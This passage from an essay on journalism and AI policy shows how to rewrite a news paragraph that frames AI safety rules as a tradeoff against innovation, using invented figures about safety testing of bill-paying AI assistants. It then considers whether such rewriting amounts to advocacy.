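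Another suggestion is to give more space to companies that don't use AI, the barriers they face, and tasks that ordinary automation or more staff would handle better. Such stories might weaken the impression that every company must adopt AI as fast as possible, an impression that makes any safety test look like falling behind. Finally, the Danish journalists propose public discussions between managers and employees, and events where companies talk openly about their mistakes. These could bring up options that neither the reporter nor the chief executive had thought of.

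PBS's *Avoiding false equivalence* tells stations that a story about cleaning up a storm-damaged coast can mention climate change without giving equal coverage to people who deny it. That advice is sensible for climate science, but a reporter who applied it to a bill on AI could leave out critics whose views half of the experts share.

### Rewriting a paragraph

Suppose a business newspaper published this invented paragraph:

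> Lawmakers are weighing AI safety against innovation as they debate new rules for AI assistants that handle money. A computer scientist warned that the technology could cause a serious financial accident. But the maker of a popular bill-paying assistant said the rules would slow innovation and hand the market to foreign rivals.

Using the figures from the earlier example of the bill-paying assistant, a reporter could write this instead:

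> A state bill would require ten weeks of safety tests for AI assistants that pay customers' bills. One company currently tests for four weeks. It estimates that its next assistant would have a 5% chance of sending large sums to the wrong people after four weeks of tests and a 2% chance after ten. Launching six weeks later would cost the company about $1.8 million. Such an error would cost it about $100 million, and would cost its customers and their banks another $900 million. Better automated tests could cut the chance to 3% in four weeks, but they would not meet the bill's requirement. Of 100 specialists surveyed, 90 called the danger serious and 45 supported the bill. The company fears that foreign rivals will launch first, although the bill would also apply to rivals that sell in the state.

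Each change addresses one of the three tests of distortion: whether wording alone changes readers' judgement, whether the coverage omits real options, and whether readers misjudge the experts.

| Change | Test it answers |
|---|---|
| "AI safety" becomes ten weeks of tests for one kind of product | Missing options: readers can support this measure and oppose others, or the reverse |
| "Slow innovation" becomes a launch six weeks later, at a cost of $1.8 million | Wording: the size of the cost no longer depends on how readers interpret "slow" |
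| Both test lengths appear with their risks | Wording: readers can compare the plans from either starting point |
| The losses to customers and banks appear beside the company's | Wording: the company's losses no longer stand out just because it was the one quoted |
| The automated tests appear | Missing options: a plan exists that is as quick as current practice and safer |
| Opinion on the danger is separate from opinion on the bill | Experts: readers can see agreement on one and division on the other |
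| The claim about rivals includes whom the bill covers | Missing options: a rule can apply to competitors too |

Most of these changes add facts, which makes the rewrite more than twice as long. Many people read only the headline, but a headline can also avoid presenting safety as a tradeoff, as in "Bill would require ten weeks of tests for AI that pays bills."

### Is this advocacy in disguise?

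A critic could object that the rewrite is an argument for the bill, because the reporter chose to include the $900 million, which makes the tests look cheap. "Innovation" may be vague, but it covers losses that nobody can count, such as a product an engineer never invents because she spent the year on compliance. A reporter who includes only measurable effects will leave those losses out.

The objection is right that choosing facts is never neutral. But the reporter also chose facts in the original paragraph, by quoting a company about its own losses and not asking about anyone else's. It is fairer to ask the same questions about every measure and print the answers, whichever side they help.

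Suppose another bill required a company with five employees to pay $400,000 for an audit of an AI tool that sorts receipts. If the audit cut the chance of a $1 million error from 2% to 1%, it would prevent an average loss of $10,000, a fortieth of its cost. A reporter asking the same questions would print those figures, and most readers would conclude that the audit was a bad idea. The reporter would also print a trade association's claim that a reporting rule would stifle innovation, along with its members' admission that the form took two days a year.

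Articles should also include losses that nobody can measure and give the reason for believing in them. The reporter can ask the company which projects it would drop, and report it if the company can't name any. Risk estimates need explaining too, since a company's 2% may be little better than a guess. The article should state who made the estimate and how, and give a range if specialists disagree.

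An editor can also test the rewrite without favouring either side, by having people read one version or the other and then answer factual questions about how long the tests take, who would pay for an error, what other plan exists and how many specialists support the bill. The better version is the one whose readers give more correct answers, even if they end up opposing the bill. The FrameWorks Institute partly judged its messages by whether they raised support for policies to prevent harm. That is a reasonable goal for a campaign, but the critic's complaint would be fair if a newspaper adopted it.
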